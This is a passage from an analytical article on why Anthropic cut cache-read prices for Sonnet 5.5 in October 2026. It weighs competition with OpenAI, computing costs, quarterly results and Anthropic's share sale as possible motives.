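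However, the matching price is weaker evidence than it looks. Opus 5.5 cache reads already cost a twentieth of its input price, and a twentieth of Sonnet's $2 input price is $0.10. Anthropic would have chosen the same price if it had only wanted to give Sonnet the same discount as Opus. That would also have fixed the oddity of the two models' cache reads costing the same.

But Anthropic could have made that correction when it launched Sonnet 5.5, since Opus 5.5 had already been on sale for six days. Instead it kept the old discount and changed it nine days later. The most obvious change in between was GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic has not confirmed that it was responding to OpenAI, but that would explain the timing of the cut as well as its size, which a tidier price list would not.

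Anthropic has also made some of these changes before OpenAI. It cut cache-read prices on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before OpenAI lowered them on GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI may have been responding to those cuts. Anthropic also moved first on subscriber credits, and OpenAI followed.

Competition explains the credit less fully. Anthropic could have copied OpenAI's Codex arrangement and let people make API calls on their plan limits, but that would have exposed it to much larger costs, because the limits on the $200 plan are worth far more than the fee. A $200 credit narrows the gap with OpenAI while capping what each subscriber can spend.

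### The cost of running the models

Cheaper computing could explain how Anthropic cut the price. OpenAI credited better caching for part of its own cuts in September. And if cache reads at a tenth of the input price were as profitable as Alderson estimated, Anthropic could halve the price and still make money on them.

This doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic's cost of serving a cache read on Sonnet 5.5 is unlikely to have halved in the nine days after the model's release. More probably, Anthropic could already afford a lower price at release and cut it later for some other reason.

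Anthropic's accounts don't show its computing costs falling relative to its sales either. Between the second quarter and the third (July to September), revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, but Sacra's figures imply that spending on compute and infrastructure rose more than 75%, to $9.9 billion. Revenue per dollar of that spending therefore fell from $2.08 to $1.72. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

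Most of the squeeze came from capacity Anthropic rented at short notice. The company said in its filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under long contracts, and Sacra puts the quarter's spending on it at $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that Anthropic arranges its long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and fills the gaps with short-term deals.

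These totals include training and research as well as serving customers, so they can't show what Anthropic earns on a cache read. The cost of serving a given task could have fallen even as the total bill grew. Still, the totals make a general fall in costs a poor explanation for the October changes, because any extra use that lower prices attracted might have had to run on the most expensive capacity.

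The October cut probably did little to encourage caching, which can help when computing power is short because a cached prompt needs much less processing. The cut raised the discount on the price of repeated input from 90% to 95%, and developers who had not set up caching to save 90% were unlikely to do so to save 95%. Cheaper reads also give developers less reason to remove old material from an agent's history, which could slightly increase the load on Anthropic's machines.

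### The share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, six weeks after the October announcement. 字母榜 links the discounts to the share sale, comparing them to the coupons a shopping centre hands out before it opens. In its view, lower prices would bring in more API calls, a more generous Max plan would attract subscribers, and developers who built Claude into their agents would keep buying tokens.

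Anthropic had reasons to worry about growth. 字母榜, citing earlier Reuters reports, says GPT-6 Astra had about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, spending on OpenAI's models had overtaken spending on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. Reuters' sources said this had led some potential investors to reconsider Anthropic's lead among business customers.

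The company's results add to this case. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic did not publish the third-quarter figures until 2 November, but its managers would have had a good idea of them by 7 October. Anthropic had at one stage planned to start marketing the shares as early as mid-October, so it may have expected investors' questions within days.

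Price cuts are a risky way to improve growth quickly, though, because they reduce revenue first. If a developer's agents cost 20% less to run, the developer has to use them 25% more for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate that price reductions on new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used Claude just as much at the higher prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

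That $600 million doesn't include the October cut, which came a week after the quarter ended. It also combines list prices with negotiated discounts, so there is no separate figure for cache reads. But it shows that Anthropic was already giving up revenue through lower prices before the listing, while growth in usage more than made up for the loss.

The October changes came too late to affect the results investors saw. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and a week later added accounts covering the period up to 30 September. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the sale. The changes could have helped with more recent indicators, such as market share or annualised revenue, which Sacra estimates rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. But most of that period came before the cuts, and Anthropic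 released several new models during it, so the increase can't show whether lower prices helped.

Anthropic could at least afford to wait for the cuts to pay off. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz also expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

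The evidence that the listing was a motive is mostly circumstantial. Any company would want to stop customers moving to a cheaper rival, whether or not it was about to sell shares. The listing may have made Anthropic respond faster, but GPT-6.1 Sol's price gave it a specific reason to cut cache-read prices on Sonnet 5.5.
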